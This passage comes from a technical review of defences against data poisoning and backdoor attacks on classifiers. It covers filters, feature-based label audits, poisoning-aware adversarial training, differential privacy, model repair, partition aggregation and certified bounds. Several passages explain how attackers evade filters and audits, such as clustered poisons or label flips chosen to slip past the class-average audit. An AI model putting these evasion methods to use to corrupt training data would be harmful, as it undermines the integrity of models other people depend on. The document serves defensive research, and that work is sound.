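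Packing the poisoned points into tight clusters defeats the last three defences. Each point then has close neighbours, and the model is more likely to fit a whole cluster than a lone outlier, so the loss on the cluster falls. Clustering need not weaken the attack. For two common linear classifiers, the team proved that repeated copies of two points, one per class, can have the same effect as any more varied set of poisons, provided the set of points the defence accepts is fixed and convex for each class. Clustering works less well against the two filters based on class averages, so the attack treats them as constraints and searches for the most harmful points they accept.

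The attacker added 3% poisoned data, and each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. Whichever filter the defender used, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. One of the new attacks barely affected the MNIST digits, as expected from the earlier certificate. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested were not designed to evade filters and failed against them.

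The attacker in these experiments had the advantage of knowing the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. All the models were linear, and the defender used one filter at a time. Still, a filter that catches existing poison may fail against poison designed to evade it.

*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) describes a filter that trains a network, discards examples to whose given labels the network assigns very low probability, and repeats. The paper reports that the filter reliably found flipped labels and back-gradient poison making up as much as 10% of the data, on seven datasets with 100 to 300 training examples each. Neither attack was designed to evade the filter, which limits what one can conclude from these results.

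### Auditing labels with independent features

FLIP creates a backdoor without putting the trigger in the victim's training images. The attacker trains models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the dataset and records how their parameters change. The attacker then relabels clean images so that training on them changes the parameters in a similar way.

Several standard filters look for poison in the features of a model trained on the suspect labels. That model has learned to fit the false labels, so its features may hide them. Dey and Islam tested this by keeping the filter fixed and changing only the features. Their filter counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. They scored it by the probability that it rates a random mislabelled image more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is chance.

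In an attack that made the model classify dogs as cats, the score was 0.546 with the poisoned model's features and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. Features from a network with the victim's architecture, trained on the correct labels, scored 0.995. The poisoned model's features were therefore poor because the network had fitted the false labels, not because it was trained with labels.

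Their best audit compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class and deletes images that match another class clearly better than their own. The table compares this audit with SPECTRE, an established filter that uses the poisoned model's features. Each result comes from retraining the victim on the data left after filtering.

| Backdoor | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
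|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | DINOv2 audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | DINOv2 audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Some of the remaining dog-to-cat successes are ordinary mistakes, since a model trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats. The audit and one retraining took about 8% longer than a single training run. SPECTRE took twice as long as a single run because the defender has to train the poisoned model first.

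Detection scores were a poor guide to safety. On the dog-to-cat attack, an existing method for finding label errors scored slightly higher than the audit (0.959 against 0.951). But after the same number of deletions and retraining, the attack success rate was 67% with that method and 26% with the audit. This is because the score covers the whole ranking, while a defender deletes only the images at the top.

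An attacker who knows about the audit can avoid it. When the attacker chose label changes that the class-average audit would overlook, the audit found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5%. However, avoiding the audit weakened the attack. After the attacker adapted and the defender deleted 5% of the data, the backdoor succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, down from 94.7%. Without the audit, the adapted attack's success rate was only four or five percentage points higher, so most of the reduction came from the constraints on the attacker.

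The experiments used one dataset, one architecture and one working trigger. DINOv2 was trained on web images resembling CIFAR-10's, so the audit might work much worse on medical scans or satellite pictures. The audit also offers no obvious protection against clean-label poison.

### Changing the training run

A defender who can't identify the poison can try to make training less sensitive to it. Random crops and flips take the least computation, but gradient-matching attacks still work well when the attacker plans for them. Stronger augmentations include mixup, which blends pairs of images, and cutout, which blanks out part of each image.

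Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to poisoning. Ordinary adversarial training raises the loss on the perturbed image itself, but targeted poison changes the prediction for some other image. Their method simulates this in every batch:

1. Split the batch at random into pretend poisons and pretend targets.
2. Take the most common label among the pretend poisons as the attacker's intended class.
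3. Perturb the pretend poisons, within a fixed limit, so that training on them would push the targets towards that class.
4. Train on the perturbed poisons and the targets together, all with their original labels.

The model thus trains on poison and its correctly labelled target together, and has to learn features that separate them. The defender doesn't need clean data or knowledge of the real target, but does have to choose a perturbation limit, and poison that exceeds it may still work. When the simulated attack is gradient matching, the method uses 5 optimisation steps per batch instead of the usual 250, partly because it can attack the current model directly. Even so, training should take several times as long as usual.

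Geiping and colleagues report that the defence withstood attackers who knew about it, and that it balanced protection and accuracy better than ordinary adversarial training. They also interpret mixup and cutout as special cases of the defence. For example, the third step amounts to mixup if the simulated attacker blends a faint copy of the target into each poison. Enlarging the budget of ordinary adversarial training is a simpler change that helps against stability attacks, but it reduces accuracy more.

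Another approach, differentially private training, limits the influence of every example. It shortens each example's gradient to a maximum length, a step called clipping, and adds random noise to the update. For datasets A and B that differ in one example, pure differential privacy guarantees that any outcome S satisfies

P(S after training on A) ≤ e^γ × P(S after training on B).

A smaller γ means stronger protection. Ten changed examples multiply the probability by at most e^(10γ). Suppose that models trained on clean data misclassify a particular stop sign in 5% of runs. With γ = 0.1, ten poisoned examples can raise that to at most 5% × 2.72 = 13.6%. With γ = 1, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Practical versions also add a small failure probability to the formula.

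A small γ requires a lot of noise, which lowers accuracy. Geiping and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as significant and cite evidence that the noise protects against poisoning more than the clipping does. They note that attackers can adapt by applying the same clipping and noise when they compute the poison.

The last option is to repair the model after training. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) fine-tune a backdoored model to make its internal features as different as possible from the original's while keeping it accurate on a small set of trusted images. They report that this removed every backdoor they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%, using trusted images equal to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet. In their experiments, adding more poison made a backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. This trade-off was weaker for an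 attacker who controlled the model's parameters, so the defence is less reassuring for downloaded teachers.

### Partition aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash to divide the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and returns the class with the most votes. Each training example can affect only one vote, which provides a guarantee against poisoning.

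Suppose 1,000 models examine a picture, with 550 voting for "stop" and 450 for "speed limit". An inserted poison enters one part of the data and affects one model. At worst, that model switches from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 100 by two. After 49 insertions or deletions the lead is still at least two. A 50th could produce a tie, and the result would depend on the tie-breaking rule. In general, the prediction survives

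⌊(N_c − N_c′ − t)/2⌋

insertions or deletions, where N_c is the winner's number of votes, N_c′ is a rival's, and t is 1 if that rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. The smallest value over all rivals is the certificate.

Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. The lead of 100 therefore protects against up to 24 altered examples.

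The proof holds whatever the inserted examples look like. But the part an example is assigned to must depend only on that example, and training on the same data must always give the same model. Without these conditions, one insertion could change the order or composition of the other parts, and so change many votes. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part before training and fix the random seed.

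A second version defends against attackers who can only flip labels. It trains each model on all the images but only its own share of the labels. The table shows how many changes the predictions for at least half of the test images can withstand.

| Dataset | Insertions or deletions | Label flips, second version |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | more than 500 | more than 600 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |
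| CIFAR-10 | 9 | more than 300 |

On MNIST, the second version kept accuracy above 93%. An earlier certified method for linear classifiers had less than 60% accuracy and could not certify most test images against even 200 flips.

The guarantee for CIFAR-10 is small compared with known attacks. Nine insertions or deletions cover only four altered images out of 50,000, whereas gradient matching often alters 500. Larger attacks may fail in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will.

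Adding models to the ensemble adds votes but leaves each model with less training data. Splitting MNIST among 3,000 models gives each an average of 20 images, which can be enough for handwritten digits but is far too few for most tasks. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) also points out that the defender may have to store thousands of models and run all of them for every prediction.

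*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models, according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs m clean examples to be accurate, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/m. If that is right, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

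### Certificates for an ordinary training run

Abstract Gradient Training certifies a single model without dividing the data. For each weight, it tracks an interval that contains every value the weight could have after any permitted poisoning.

For example, a training run might use batches of 100 examples, a learning rate of 0.1, and gradients clipped to between −1 and 1 for each weight. Replacing one example changes the sum of the gradients for a weight by at most 2, and so changes the weight by at most 0.1 × 2/100 = 0.002 in either direction. At the next step, uncertainty about the weights makes the gradients of the clean examples uncertain too, so the interval of possible values for each weight keeps growing. If every set of weights possible at the end of training gives an input the same class, the prediction for that input is certified.

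The method usually adds less than twice the time of ordinary training, according to Sosnin and colleagues. But the intervals are often much too wide, because the method lets every weight take its own worst value, even when no single poisoned dataset could produce all those values. Useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data, and they are particularly difficult to obtain for classification with many classes.

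On MNIST, the team reduced each image to 32 features and considered only label flips. The method produced certificates in seconds, compared with about 20 hours for partition aggregation with 3,000 models, but partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees in every case tested.

The results were more useful for fine-tuning. The team took a model that separated normal from abnormal retinal scans and retrained its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a disease new to the model. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong, equal to 20% of the new disease's scans. Retraining one layer is a much smaller problem to certify than training a deep network from scratch.

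Solving an optimisation problem for the weights gives narrower intervals than interval arithmetic. In a test with 128 training points, ten parameters and one possible label flip, interval arithmetic took 2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 340. Encoding the whole training run exactly reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) compromises by solving a mixed-integer problem for one training step at a time. Such a problem combines continuous quantities, such as weights, with yes-or-no choices, such as whether a label is flipped.

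*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* expresses the choice of poison, every training step and the final test as a single mixed-integer programming problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also calculates an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. If an attack reaches that limit, it is the worst possible attack.

So far this works only for very small problems. The experiments used models with a single linear layer, between 80 and 320 training examples, and a one-hour time limit. On a two-dimensional dataset of 100 points, the solver proved the optimum only for five label flips or fewer. For larger attacks it still gave a valid bound, whereas the faster interval-based methods certified 0% accuracy on all the datasets.

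### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What the attacker may do | What the guarantee covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter bound | Add a limited share of examples | Average test loss | Convex loss, similar training and test data, little harm to clean data from the filter |
| Clipping with noise | Change a limited number of examples | The probability of an outcome | The attacker doesn't control or know the noise |
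| Partition aggregation | Insert or delete a limited number of examples | The prediction for each input | A fixed hash and repeatable training |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Alter examples within limits, or replace a limited number | The prediction for each input, or average performance | Fixed initial weights and data order |
| Exact mixed-integer method | Alter examples within limits, or replace a limited number | The worst result on chosen test inputs | Fixed initial weights and data order, and a very small model |

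Most of these guarantees hold even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The last two methods assume a fixed data order, so a replacement example must take the same place in the same batch as the original. Their proofs don't cover an extra example that shifts all the later ones.

A certificate from partition aggregation remains useful if the defender's dataset is already poisoned. The theorem holds for any two datasets, so a prediction certified against 49 insertions or deletions matches the one from the unknown clean dataset if the two datasets differ by at most that many. The defender still has to guess how much poison there is. The clean dataset's prediction could also be wrong, which is why Sosnin and colleagues distinguish predictions certified as stable from those certified as correct.

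### Certifying against poisoning and evasion together

A certificate against poisoning and a separate certificate against evasion don't together guarantee that a classifier withstands both attacks at once. Suppose a classifier returns "stop" when its score, wx − 0.5, is positive, with weight w = 1 and input x = 1. If poisoning can move w anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3, the lowest score is 0.2 and the answer is still "stop". If evasion can move x over the same range while w stays at 1, the lowest score is again 0.2. But if both happen, the score can fall to 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.01, and the answer changes.

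A joint certificate therefore has to check every possible altered input against every possible set of weights. *FullCert* (2024) describes its method as the first to do this with a deterministic guarantee. The method covers small changes to all the training examples, but not arbitrary replacements of a few. Abstract Gradient Training extends the joint guarantee to other attackers, and the exact method could do so by treating the test input as another unknown. Combining randomised training with smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee instead.

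Partition aggregation provides part of this protection. Its theorem applies to any input, including one with a trigger, so a limited amount of poison cannot change the outcome of the vote on that input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger would not fool models trained without poison, because partition aggregation does not prevent ordinary evasion.

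The joint guarantees are still weak for images. In the retinal-scan experiment, Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker change the training images and the test image by the same amount. They had pretrained the model to resist small changes to its inputs. Even with no poisoned examples, a test-time change of 0.009 per pixel brought certified accuracy below 50%, and allowing poisoning lowered it further.
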